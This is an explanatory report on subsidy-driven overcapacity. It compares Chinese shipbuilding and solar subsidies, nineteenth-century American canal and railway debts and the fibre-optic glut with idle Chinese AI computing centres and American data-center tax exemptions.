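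The study compares each city that adopted a solar subsidy with a group of cities that never did, weighted so that their solar industries had followed the same path before the subsidy. The estimated effect is the difference between them afterwards. Patenting rose by 64%, or about eight extra patents a year. Revenue, production capacity, exports and the number of firms also rose sharply, and the effects lasted. Subsidies for making panels helped the local industry more than subsidies for installing them, which makes sense because a city that pays for installation can buy its panels elsewhere.

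A city could achieve all this by taking firms from its neighbours, leaving the country no better off. To test for that, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues fitted their local results into a model of the whole country, in which cities trade, compete for business and learn from each other's inventions. In the model, the subsidies account for 38% of the growth in solar revenue and half of the fall in panel prices, which dropped by 91% between 2004 and 2019. Chinese citizens gained $1.65 for every $1 of subsidy, and about twice as much once the model includes the value of avoided carbon emissions.

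Of the cases here, solar gives the best reason to think that a race among local governments can be worth its waste. But part of the gap between the solar and shipbuilding returns comes from what the two studies measure. The 18% return on ships counts only the profits of Chinese firms, and including Chinese shipowners raises it to just 24%. The solar figure counts cheaper energy for Chinese consumers.

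Barwick and colleagues looked for signs that Chinese shipyards became cheaper to run as they or their rivals built more ships. They found none, which fits a mature technology. Solar firms, by contrast, were still learning, and their inventions spread from city to city. In the solar model, innovation subsidies were the best value of the three kinds. That result depends on the model's assumptions, because no city offered an innovation subsidy without also offering a production subsidy.

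The data end in 2020, before the latest glut. In 2024 the world's factories could make more than twice as many panels as people installed, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, and a price war followed. In late 2026 more than 90% of the major Chinese manufacturers were making net losses (*Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA*, 2026). The largest companies together lost about 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first nine months of the year, though Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026) notes better results in the third quarter.

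Chinese demand is unlikely to absorb the surplus soon. The forecast in PV Tech's *China to add 180-240GW of new solar PV capacity in 2026* is well below the 315 gigawatts that China added in 2025. Investors have responded by building less. Investment in new Chinese clean technology factories fell by 70% between 2023 and 2025, with solar leading the decline, according to Clean Investment Monitor.

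Consolidation in the solar industry is at an earlier stage than in shipbuilding, and officials are now trying to speed it up. In August 2026, eight makers of polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels, promised not to sell below a cost benchmark (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). A month later the government moved to set standards for energy use and cost accounting, which Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes as a shift from expanding capacity to market discipline.

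These losses qualify the favourable verdict but do not overturn it. Price falls last when factories learn to make panels for less. When a glut leads factories to sell below cost, their owners and lenders pay for the discount, which ends once enough factories close. The rise in patenting suggests that much of the earlier fall in prices was lasting. Some of the recent fall is temporary, and foreign buyers share the benefit while the losses fall mostly in China.

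### American canals and railways

American states competed to finance transport on their own credit in the 1830s. New York had opened the Erie Canal in 1825 at a cost of about $7 million, and tolls more than repaid the debt. Other states borrowed to build canals and railways, expecting similar tolls. By 1841 the states owed close to $200 million.

Indiana, with fewer than 700,000 people, authorised $10 million of borrowing in 1836. To win enough votes, legislators spread the work over many districts, so crews started canals, roads and a railway at the same time. The money ran out in 1839 with most projects unfinished. Michigan borrowed $5 million in 1837, the year it became a state, largely to build three railways across the same peninsula.

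A financial panic in 1837 and a longer depression from 1839 ended the lending. In 1841 and 1842, eight states and the territory of Florida stopped paying their creditors. Indiana, Illinois, Michigan, Maryland and Pennsylvania had borrowed mainly for transport, while the southern defaults stemmed more from state-backed banks.

Nobody recorded utilisation rates for these works, but their later history gives some idea of how useful they were. Michigan sold two half-built railways to private companies in 1846 for $2.5 million in total, and both lines reached Chicago by 1852. They were worth finishing because railways were a better technology than canals. Indiana finished its main canal to the Ohio River in 1853, but railways were taking over its traffic at about that time, and its southern stretch soon fell out of use.

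Taxpayers in several states responded by restricting state borrowing and investment. New York's constitution of 1846 required a popular vote for most large new debts. Michigan's of 1850 barred the state from investing in such projects, and Indiana's of 1851 banned most state borrowing. These limits didn't apply to towns and counties, and railway companies turned to them next. A company could ask every town along two possible routes for money and build along the one whose towns offered more, much like the firms in Slattery's auctions. Many towns issued bonds for lines that failed or never arrived.

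Some towns then tried to escape the debts. Iowa's highest court decided that the state's cities had never had the power to issue railway bonds, but in 1864 the United States Supreme Court made the city of Dubuque pay anyway. In 1870 Illinois capped local debt and stopped towns from lending to private companies or buying their shares, and more states did the same after another wave of defaults in the 1870s. A government that could no longer buy a railway's shares could often still exempt a company from tax, because the rules dealt with borrowing.

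### Fibre-optic cable

Private investors and lenders supplied nearly all the money for the fibre boom of the late 1990s, after a 1996 American law opened telecommunications to more competition. The boom is a test of whether surplus digital infrastructure gets used later, and it shows that an industry can overbuild enormously without subsidies. Because so little of the money was public, it cannot show what happens when governments bid against each other.

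Telecom companies expected internet traffic to double every few months, but it was doubling about once a year. Each built its own national network, and much of the cable ran along the same routes. According to estimates from the early 2000s, around 5% or less of American long-distance fibre carried any traffic. The rest was "dark", meaning nobody had attached the lasers and receivers needed to send signals through it.

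The low figure somewhat overstates the error. Digging the trench is the expensive part, so it makes sense to lay far more fibre than the first customers need. But the industry also added to its own surplus when engineers learned to send dozens of signals down one fibre in different colours of light, which multiplied the capacity of every cable already in the ground.

The telecom industry consolidated through bankruptcy. WorldCom's, in July 2002, was the largest in American history at the time. Global Crossing, which had laid cable under the Atlantic and Pacific, failed the same year with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. New owners who had paid so little could sell capacity at prices too low for the original builders to have survived.

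Demand for the fibre eventually came from video, cloud computing and links between data centers. Level 3, a network builder that survived the crash, bought Global Crossing in 2011 and is now part of the American company Lumen. In August 2024 Lumen announced $5 billion of new business driven by demand for AI, much of it for connecting data centers. Some of this business uses new fibre, which Lumen can pull through spare ducts that Level 3 buried beside its first cables. The routes are the most durable thing the boom left behind, because Lumen can reuse them without digging again.

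### What carries over to AI chips

Cheap land and quick licences did more than other subsidies to fragment Chinese shipbuilding, and cities offer data centers much the same things. These offers reward a company for starting to build, whatever its costs turn out to be. If data centers respond as shipyards did, such offers will attract more small and weak operators than help with running costs or expansion would. Subsidising data centers while everyone else is building probably also lowers the return. When Barwick and colleagues simulated spending the same production and investment subsidies on shipbuilding at different times, the return was 38% in the boom and 70% in the slump.

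A small shipyard and a small data center face similar limits. Nanjing Dongze's slipways can hold ships of up to 50,000 tonnes, so the yard cannot build giant tankers even when demand for them is high. It could still find buyers because there is also demand for smaller ships. Similarly, a data center too small to train a leading model can still serve inference if enough customers want it at that location and price.

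Solar's better result may not carry over easily to data centers. Firms in the subsidised cities made solar panels and got better at making them. A city that subsidises a data center is mostly helping its owner buy chips, so much of the learning happens at the companies that design and make the chips, often in another country. The city might still gain if cheaper compute helps local firms invent things, as cheaper freight helped Chinese exporters, but that benefit is harder to trace and easier for city officials to exaggerate.

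The greatest difference from earlier booms is how long the assets last. Docks were worth buying after ten idle years, and ducts from around 2000 are still useful. Fibre gained capacity while it lay unused, because new equipment at each end could send more through the same glass. Nobody can upgrade an old AI chip in that way, and AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. Owners of surplus chips therefore have to find customers quickly. In the earlier example of the ten cities, where demand grew by 50% a year, that took nearly three years.

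A data center's building, power connection and cooling are more like a shipyard, because they can outlast several generations of chips, although new chips may need more power or a different kind of cooling. These parts make up about a third of a data center's total cost, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Years after a site goes bankrupt, a buyer could still want it for its grid connection alone, when the original chips are worth little.

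Chips can also be moved, unlike docks, canals and buried cable. Whoever bought the Nanjing Dongze shipyard had to build ships in Nanjing, but the buyer of a failed data center's chips can resell them in small lots or install them in another country. Even with a complete record of the site, officials would need to find out where its chips went.

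## How much of China's AI computing capacity stands idle, and why?

By most published estimates, AI data centers sponsored by Chinese local governments run well below half of capacity, but China's largest cloud companies complain that they can't get enough chips. Both accounts can be true because they describe different machines with different owners. However, the estimates are less reliable than their wide circulation suggests, and none clearly covers the whole country.

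### What local governments offer

Much of the money comes from state-backed finance companies, which Chinese cities created to borrow for roads, housing and industrial parks. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), an article by a Chinese technology commentator, reports that these companies pay for most local computing centres and were already deep in debt. A computing centre suits them because it qualifies as digital infrastructure. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (Guancha, 2026), an analysis from a Chinese news site, says that a centre goes on the balance sheet as an asset and attracts policy funds and bank loans.

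Cities also sell special bonds, a type of local government debt that must fund particular projects. Caixin Global's *For China’s Local Governments, AI Won’t Replace Real Estate* (2026) links these bonds to the property slump, because local governments hope AI centres will bring the growth that property once did. A Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025), based on government procurement documents, put state investment in computing centres at 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion) in 2024, ten times the 2023 figure. It reported another 12.4 billion yuan in the first part of 2025, mostly in Xinjiang in the far west.

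*Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in an Australian think tank's The Strategist, reports that local governments have added rent reductions, tax breaks and housing support. Some also provide large areas of land. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the southern city of Dongguan announced a 9,000-acre computing park on a barren island, at a cost of 100 billion yuan.

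Compute vouchers, which appeared in 2023, go to customers instead of builders. Some southern coastal cities pay up to 10 million yuan a year, while provincial capitals in the north-east cap the subsidy at 1 million yuan per firm, according to *Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026), an article on a Chinese investment-promotion site. Some cities in the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai, cover up to half the bill and let firms combine provincial, city and district subsidies. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, budgets 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers and 20 million for vouchers to buy AI models, according to 廉 (2026). It has also set up a 3-billion-yuan fund for computing, AI and data businesses. Jiujiang, a smaller city on the Yangtze, has a 2-billion-yuan fund and has already invested 1.085 billion, mainly in power and computing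 infrastructure, according to 张 and 徐 (2026).

Vouchers do little where there is little demand for compute. The investment-promotion article describes an unnamed manufacturing city in the Yangtze River Delta that had a small AI industry and little need for compute, but introduced vouchers because its neighbours had them. The city issued only some of the vouchers, and firms redeemed very few of those. An unspent voucher costs taxpayers almost nothing, unlike an unused server, which still has to be paid for.

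In November 2025 China also began to introduce power subsidies of up to 50% for data centers that use Chinese chips. These chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. If they needed twice as much, halving the price of power would cancel the extra cost. Like vouchers, the subsidies reward owners for running chips, so they should raise utilisation at existing data centers.

The owner may still lose money. In one common arrangement, a state-owned company buys the servers and the city subsidises only the AI firms that rent them. The company barely covers its daily running costs and has to absorb the fall in the servers' value. It writes the chips off over four or five years, but a new generation arrives about every two, when half or more of the purchase price is still on the books. Some tenants are shell companies that set up an office to collect the subsidy while their engineers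 stay elsewhere.

### Where the idleness figures come from

People discussing idle compute in China mostly quote four figures. MIT Technology Review brought one to English readers in March 2025, according to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). Another comes from the Reuters story. The other two come from Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, and CAICT, and 赛格大道 cites both.

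| Figure | Who produced it | What it covers | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% unused | Chinese news outlets, by March 2025 | Newly built computing resources | Whether "unused" means empty racks or idle chips |
| 20–30% in use | Four people who spoke to Reuters, July 2025 | Data centers from the local building boom | Which kind of use |
| About 30% in use | Inspur's AI research institute | AI computing centres, national average | Which kind of use, and how many centres |
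| 36.8% in use | CAICT, for 2025 | 1.4 billion card-hours used out of 3.8 billion supplied | Whose chips count as supply |

The figure of "up to 80%" is an upper limit and covers only new capacity. If a country doubled its capacity in a year, with the old half 60% in use and the new half 20%, 40% of its total capacity would be in use. By mid-2026, a report from the bank JPMorgan had made the much larger claim that up to 80% of all Chinese data centers might be idle. Guancha objects that this estimate mixes AI centers with ordinary web hosting, cloud computing and supercomputers.

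Reuters' range relies on anonymous insiders, who may know their own centers well but be guessing about the rest. That four of them agree gives the range some support, though less if they had all read the same trade press. The Strategist gives the same range for some western data centers, a narrower group than the one Reuters was writing about.

Inspur sells servers, so it can observe the market and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little its customers use them. Its 30% utilisation figure is poor if it measures the share of time that chips are busy, but only a little low if it measures useful arithmetic as a share of the chips' peak, since CAICT counts 40–50% as good for a training cluster.

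CAICT's card-hour figures are the most informative of the four because they have a unit and two totals, so they can be checked. A year has 8,760 hours, so about 434,000 chips running around the clock could supply the 3.8 billion card-hours. But CAICT's 2025 report cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that more than 2.7 million AI accelerator chips went to the Chinese market in 2024 alone. Some of those chips were small or went into other kinds of machine, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap. CAICT's total therefore seems to leave out most of the country's AI chips. It probably counts compute that owners offer to others and omits what the big technology companies keep for themselves.

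On this count, 2.4 billion card-hours went unused in 2025, equivalent to 274,000 chips sitting idle all year. Some of that would be quiet nights and gaps between jobs at centres that have customers. 赛格大道 makes the stronger claim that more than half of China's 500-odd AI centres stand vacant. None of the figures supports this, because an average utilisation of 30% could mean that every centre is 30% busy or that a few are full and the others empty.

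The state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* described a centre in a western city, designed for about a thousand chips, where under half of the racks were filled and the installed servers were under 30% used. Less than 15% of the planned capacity was therefore in use. The centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run, or at least 22 yuan per hour of chip use. The same spending would have come to about 3.4 yuan per hour if all thousand chips had been in constant use.

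At other sites, most of the missing capacity is chips that nobody has installed. At one western computing park, less than 20% of the racks are full in a new hall meant for 100,000 Chinese chips. Headlines about idle compute could refer to either kind of site.

China's total AI computing capacity is also uncertain. CAICT put it at 788 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) in June 2025. Six months later the official total was 1,590 exaflops, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Capacity may have doubled in half a year, or the two agencies may count differently. Either way, the four figures cannot show whether idleness is growing or shrinking, because each measures something different.

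### The companies that can't get enough

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors in 2026 that almost no card in the company's cloud servers was idle. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal (2026) that the company had long been short of compute and that this was holding back growth in the use of its models. Tencent's capital spending rose by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan. Its president said spending fell below target because for long stretches the company couldn't buy the GPUs it wanted. In the first quarter of 2026, Tencent spent another 31.9 billion yuan.

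Cloud companies want investors to think that demand is strong, and Wu's remark may mean only that customers or internal teams have reserved every chip, whether or not the chips are in use. Tencent's spending is stronger evidence of a real shortage, because the company missed its own investment target for lack of chips.

In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis study buildings instead of chips, mapping more than 1,000 Chinese facilities individually. They reject the idea that "China is empty" as a lazy assumption, and point out that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. They also find high vacancy and heavy price competition among landlords, alongside a shortage of AI capacity. SemiAnalysis sells the database behind these findings, so it has a reason to criticize other estimates,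 but its findings don't fully support either side of the argument.

One explanation for the idle capacity is that, while American data centers developed to serve a few very large tenants on campuses of several hundred megawatts, Chinese ones began by renting small amounts of space to many customers. AI then brought in tenants who wanted whole buildings. An older hall may have plenty of empty racks that lack the power for even one machine with eight AI chips. A large tenant also has little reason to settle for such a hall, because Chinese builders routinely finish a new 100-megawatt facility in under twelve months.

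The national utilisation rate depends on how the chips are divided between local centres and big companies. Suppose local centres' chips are 30% busy and the big companies' chips are 90% busy. The national average would be 60% if local centres held half of all the chips, and 78% if they held a fifth. Judging by spending, the local share could be modest, since all the state procurement that Reuters found for 2024 came to less than a third of what Tencent alone invested the next year. But the procurement documents may omit much of what state-owned companies and private builders spent on a city's behalf.

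### Why the spare capacity doesn't meet the demand

Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Zheng described mismatches in location, time and chip type.

The geographic mismatch goes back to a national strategy that Beijing named "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in 2021. It aimed to move computing from the crowded coast to inland provinces with cool weather, empty land and plentiful wind and solar power. Solar power could cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, compared with up to 0.43 in parts of the east. Western centres were to take work that could tolerate delays, such as training, while eastern ones handled anything that needed an instant answer. The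 building boom followed from 2022.

Cheaper electricity saves little. Eight H100 chips draw 10 kilowatts, so power that is 0.24 yuan cheaper per kilowatt-hour saves roughly 0.3 yuan per card-hour, before cooling. In the thousand-chip centre described above, low use added about 19 yuan to the cost of each working hour, more than any discount on electricity could offset. Western sites also had to pay more to send data over long distances and had trouble finding skilled staff and local customers.

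Commentators often also blame network latency for the idle capacity. The programme aimed for a maximum latency of 20 milliseconds by 2025. In July 2025, a project manager told Reuters that many remote sites still missed this target, but in November CAICT wrote that connections between the programme's eight official hubs had basically met it. Both can be true because many data centers are outside the hubs. Shaanxi province, which Beijing had not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one.

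Most AI services can tolerate more delay than that. CAICT gives typical limits of about 50 milliseconds for text chat, 100 for talking robots and 200 for generating images or video. Distance is therefore a clearer obstacle to high-speed trading than to chatbots. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has attracted DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies with cheap power and a location fairly close to Beijing. Its operating and planned capacity reached 12.5 gigawatts by June 2026, though most of that must still be planned, since only about 1.2 gigawatts was running in 2025. Even a remote county can find customers. Lichuan, in the mountains of Hubei, began offering DeepSeek's models from its computing centre in February 2025 and reported a fill rate above 80% within three months. CAICT chose Lichuan as a model case, so it is unlikely to be typical.

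Small or badly connected clusters are harder to fix. In 2024 officials and companies issued 458 tenders for AI computing centres, and the trend reached places such as Dong'e, a county in Shandong that planned a 1.5-billion-yuan centre. Such sites are too small to train a leading model. They may also handle smaller jobs poorly because, as Guancha observes, a thousand chips with slow connections and crude scheduling can get less done than two hundred carefully tuned ones.

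Many centres also have chips that customers don't want to use. AI developers around the world have built their tools on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. A firm that moves to a Chinese chip has to rewrite and test code, and its engineers have to learn new tools, so the whole project may be more expensive even if the rent is lower. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) puts incompatible chips first among the industry's problems, ahead of the scattering of supply among many owners and regions. A centre that mixes several makes of chip is even harder to rent out as one machine.

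At the same time, China doesn't have enough Chinese chips. 赛格大道 estimates that SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 on its most advanced line, while demand will be at least 4.2 million. Chips probably sit idle despite this shortage because they are hard to use, and a city's computing centre usually lacks the engineers that a large company has to make them useful. Once a city has bought the chips, they stay there even if a large company could make better use of them.

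Poor operation leaves some of the remaining capacity idle. CAICT criticises local centres for putting construction ahead of operation. Many still rent out whole racks or bare machines, although their customers would rather pay for a finished job. According to Zheng, few charge less at night, so chips that customers compete for at busy hours sit unused at other times.

Officials have had little reason to fix these problems, because their superiors ask about other things. Local governments report how much they have invested, how many racks they have, their total theoretical computing power and whether they have met the plan. A company that runs a centre tracks card-hours sold, how reliably the cluster works and what it costs to answer a million words' worth of requests. A city can therefore report success even when its centre is failing by the operator's measures. This fits Zuo's argument,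 in a study of local targets, that officials respond to signals from above whether or not their careers depend on it. Beijing wanted computing power that foreign governments couldn't cut off, and a new building full of racks was the easiest way for a mayor to show progress.

### Subsidies, export controls or the shift to inference?

The order of events rules out one popular explanation. In early 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched leading American systems at a fraction of the cost, and many smaller Chinese companies gave up training large models of their own. AIwire describes a collapse in demand for training centres just as hundreds were about to open. But The Star's *Tech war* (2024) had already reported a glut of AI data centers and mismatched GPUs in October 2024. DeepSeek may have deepened the surplus, but it did not start it. (The most striking number in that article, a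 utilisation rate below 5% on privately held servers, is for ordinary processors and says nothing about AI chips.)

The wider shift from training to inference is a more likely explanation. Planners in 2023 and 2024 expected that whoever owned a huge training cluster would control the industry, and they put centres where power was cheap. But most customers wanted to run finished models. It is unclear how far demand has shifted. In its 2026 report, CAICT puts training at over 70% of current demand, but it also cites, in a footnote, an IDC forecast that inference would make up 72.6% of China's AI compute by 2025.

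Yet the growth of inference should have helped many local centres, since small centres can serve that demand, as Lichuan did. Chinese models processed about 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day at the start of 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026. If centres are still using only 30% of their capacity after a rise of more than a thousandfold, the quality and location of that capacity are a bigger problem than the kind of work customers want.

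American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, explain much of the shortage. Because of them, Tencent couldn't spend its budget and some Chinese companies rent chips abroad. They also pushed local centres towards chips with weaker software. But the controls should also have made every decent chip in China more valuable, and so helped fill any centre that had them. Without the controls, large companies would have less need for second-best chips, and many local centres might be even emptier. Export controls also don't explain why a county with hardly any AI firms ordered a computing centre.

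Subsidies and official targets better explain the idle capacity. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments built without regard to the market because they expected the state and its companies to be the customers. CAICT, a state institute with no interest in embarrassing local officials, says the centers led by local governments and state-owned companies most need to improve their value. Many of the builders knew little about AI and entered the business for the subsidies, cheap electricity and state loans. Fang Cunbao, a data center executive who left the industry, told MIT Technology Review that early builders made money but that "now it's just people chasing policy loopholes".

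This does not prove that subsidies caused the idle capacity. A fair test would compare subsidised centres with unsubsidised ones of the same age, size and location. Comparing a county's centre with Alibaba's cloud is not a fair test, because Alibaba has better software, far more customers and its own chip designs. Private optimism also played a part. Of more than 140 companies that registered in 2024 to build large models, only about 10% were still active at the end of the year. Losing the rest would have emptied some centres, whoever had paid for them.

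Subsidies and targets, more than building ahead of demand, seem to be the main reason that so many centres exist in places without customers. There is less reason to build early in China, where a large site can go up in under a year, and western China has idle chips as well as empty halls. Export controls and poor software help explain why companies that badly need compute don't rent these centres.

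### How Beijing has tried to slow the building

The central government encouraged the boom before it tried to restrain it. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other departments, called for more AI compute and set yearly targets for 2023 to 2025. By 2025, the ministry's slogan for improving data centers included reducing overcapacity, according to a translator's note to MIIT's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025).

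China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, began a nationwide review early in 2025. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March that year and barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. A person familiar with the review told Reuters that new projects would need a signed agreement from a buyer of compute and a minimum utilisation rate. The purchase agreement is a sensible requirement because it makes builders find customers before construction. Local governments were already cancelling more projects, from 11 in 2023 to more than 100 in the eighteen months before July 2025.

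That month Xi Jinping complained to officials that new projects were always in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, in remarks the *People's Daily* put on its front page, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). Six weeks later Zhang Kailin, an official at the planning agency, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" and to have each province build on its own strengths, Fortune (2025) reported.

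China's central government has also restated that data centers should have a utilisation rate of at least 60%. Cities whose existing centers are less than 50% used may not add large new ones. How strict these rules are depends largely on how officials measure use. If inspectors count filled racks, as the Beijing city government's glossary does, a center can pass with 60% of its racks filled and the chips in them busy 30% of the time, so 18% of its capacity is in use. An owner short of the target could meet it by buying servers that nobody needs. A minimum for card-hours sold would be harder to meet with idle machines.

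Some cities have found ways around the limits. A private firm may build the centre and lease it out, on condition that it also brings new companies to the city. Or a state-owned company may buy servers without formally building a computing centre. The head of one such company in eastern China said, "This workaround allows us to circumvent regulatory guidance." In May 2026 the state news agency Xinhua was still warning of a vicious cycle of competition for computing investment.

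Construction continued in 2026. In July, work began on a 5.1-billion-yuan centre in Qingyang, one of the western hubs, with 8,860 racks designed to hold 100,000 chips. Jinan, in the east, announced a network of the same size that month. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, opened the first half of a 5-billion-yuan centre. The ban on small projects may have encouraged larger ones, although a hall designed for 100,000 chips becomes a large cluster only once the chips are installed.

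Local officials still had reasons to keep building after Beijing's rebuke. Of the country's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 name AI in their new five-year plans, and officials in each worry about falling behind neighbouring cities. They could also point out that some companies were short of compute and that the central government had never asked them to stop altogether. Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI* notes that the planning agency warned against blind investment but also promised stronger support for expanding compute. The industry ministry is working with the three state telecoms companies on a national network through which centres could sell their surplus compute.

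Guizhou, one of the programme's main western provinces, is among the most indebted in China. Its economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country, according to figures from a Taiwanese research institute cited in The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). Residents near its data centers told reporters that the centers had brought new roads and jobs. Researchers were more doubtful about the wider gains, but they expected the building to continue because Beijing regards computing power as a source of national strength. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at the American think tank RAND, suggests that the government may see underused centers as "a necessary evil" in building that strength.

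## Have subsidies in the United States and elsewhere produced idle capacity?

American states have given up billions of dollars in tax revenue to attract data centers, but the United States shows little sign of the empty racks and unwanted chips found in many Chinese local computing centers. Space for rent is scarce, and finished buildings are more likely to lack electricity than tenants. Owners rarely publish how much their chips are used, so the American evidence is mostly about purchases, leases and power.

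### How a sales tax exemption works

Most American states charge a sales tax, which the buyer pays on top of the price. A company that buys $1 billion of servers in Texas, where the state rate is 6.25%, would normally owe $62.5 million. About three dozen states waive the tax for data centers that meet certain conditions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*. Virginia, the world's largest data center market, requires an investment of $150 million and 50 well-paid jobs, with lower minimums in poor areas. Qualifying data centers and their tenants can then buy servers, cabling, cooling equipment and generators tax-free.

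The state pays out no money but loses tax revenue, and the loss depends on how much the companies buy. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, explains that companies usually replace their computer equipment every five years and save the tax each time.

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity needs $26 billion of servers and networking. On that estimate, filling a one-gigawatt site in Texas would save its owner about $1.6 billion, and refilling it every five years at the same price would bring the total saving to $6.5 billion over twenty years. In Washington State, replacements seem to matter more than new sites. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the governor's office expected $60 million a year from taxing replacement servers and a little over $25 million from ending the remaining exemption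 for new data centers.

Texas lost between $5 million and $30 million a year to its sales tax exemption for data centers from 2014 to 2022. The loss passed $150 million in 2023 and will be at least $1.3 billion in 2026, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). At the state sales tax rate of 6.25%, the 2026 loss implies about $21 billion of exempt purchases in one year. Three years ago the state comptroller expected the exemption to cost about $180 million over the two-year budget for 2027 and 2028. The comptroller's office now expects the state to lose $3.2 billion over two years.

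Other states also failed to foresee the cost. Bloomberg Government's figures mix early projections with actual losses, but all of them rose steeply.

| State | Early figure | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million a year, projected | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 | 16-fold |
| Texas | $130 million, projected | Over $1 billion in fiscal 2025 | About 8-fold |
| Georgia | $10 million in 2020 | $625 million in 2026 | About 60-fold |
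| Illinois | $10 million at the start | $370 million after four years | 37-fold |
| Ohio | $20 million in fiscal 2019 | $142 million, forecast for the next fiscal year | 7-fold |

Ohio sets no limit on how many agreements it can sign or how much tax it can forgo. In 2014 it granted Amazon an exemption that could last until 2055, at an estimated cost of $77 million. Policy Matters Ohio, a group that opposes the subsidies, thinks Amazon's expansions could raise that cost twentyfold.

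Such growth is bad for state budgets, but it is also evidence against one kind of waste, data centers that are built and left empty. Companies don't buy servers for empty halls, so a state that forgoes tax on $21 billion of purchases must have a lot of equipment going into its buildings. The figures don't show whether that equipment is being used.

States check the conditions unevenly. Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing* that by July 2026 Texas had audited only 20 of its 138 qualified data centers and found six of those 20 out of compliance. If auditors started with the sites that looked most doubtful, the other 118 may comply at a higher rate.

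Some opponents of repealing the tax exemption for data center equipment deny that it is a subsidy. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment, including factory machines, so taxing servers would single out one industry. Exempting equipment makes economic sense because a tax on a machine raises the price of whatever the machine produces, which the state may then tax again. But Virginia exempts a company that spends $150 million on a data center and taxes a small firm that buys one server for its office, whereas a general rule for business equipment would treat them alike.

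### Do the tax breaks add data centers or move them?

In *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), JLARC judged that Virginia's exemption "appears relatively effective". Georgia's evaluators later took from that work an estimate that 90% of data center construction would not have happened without the tax break. By 2024 JLARC was more cautious, writing that nobody could determine the exemption's importance precisely, although company representatives had called it a key consideration. Those companies save hundreds of millions of dollars a year from the exemption, so they have an incentive to call it important.

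JLARC also compared the largest American markets. Only two, California and northern New Jersey, charge sales tax on data center equipment, and both are small given how close they are to Silicon Valley and New York's banks. This suggests that the tax matters, but land and electricity are also expensive there, and a comparison of so few markets cannot separate these causes.

The most detailed estimate comes from Georgia. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, used state records on 34 data centers that had claimed or applied for the exemption, plus commercial data on active, unfinished and announced centers in all 50 states. Using a statistical model that accounted for competing exemptions in neighbouring states, they attributed 30% of Georgia's data center construction to the exemption. Their University of Georgia institute had used Virginia's 90% in its previous study,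 in 2022, when it had almost no local data.

Georgia is now estimated to forgo tax on a hundred data centers for every thirty that its exemption attracts. The summary in the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) puts the forgone state tax at $474.2 million in fiscal 2025 and the extra tax from the activity attracted at $41.5 million, or about 9 cents per dollar forgone. The state also gained an estimated 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 permanent ones. The auditors corrected these figures after their first version overstated the jobs and the payback, according to Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB (2026).

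JLARC estimates a much higher return for Virginia, 48 cents per dollar, which it considers moderate compared with the state's other incentives. If Justice and Shepherd had kept the 90% assumption, Georgia's return would have been about 26 cents instead of 9. Much of the difference between the two states may therefore come from what evaluators assume would have happened without the exemption.

A report for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation estimated that ending Ohio's exemption would cut data center investment and job creation by about a third, which is close to the Georgia result. A business group has more reason to exaggerate this effect than to understate it, so the old figure of 90% looks even less likely.

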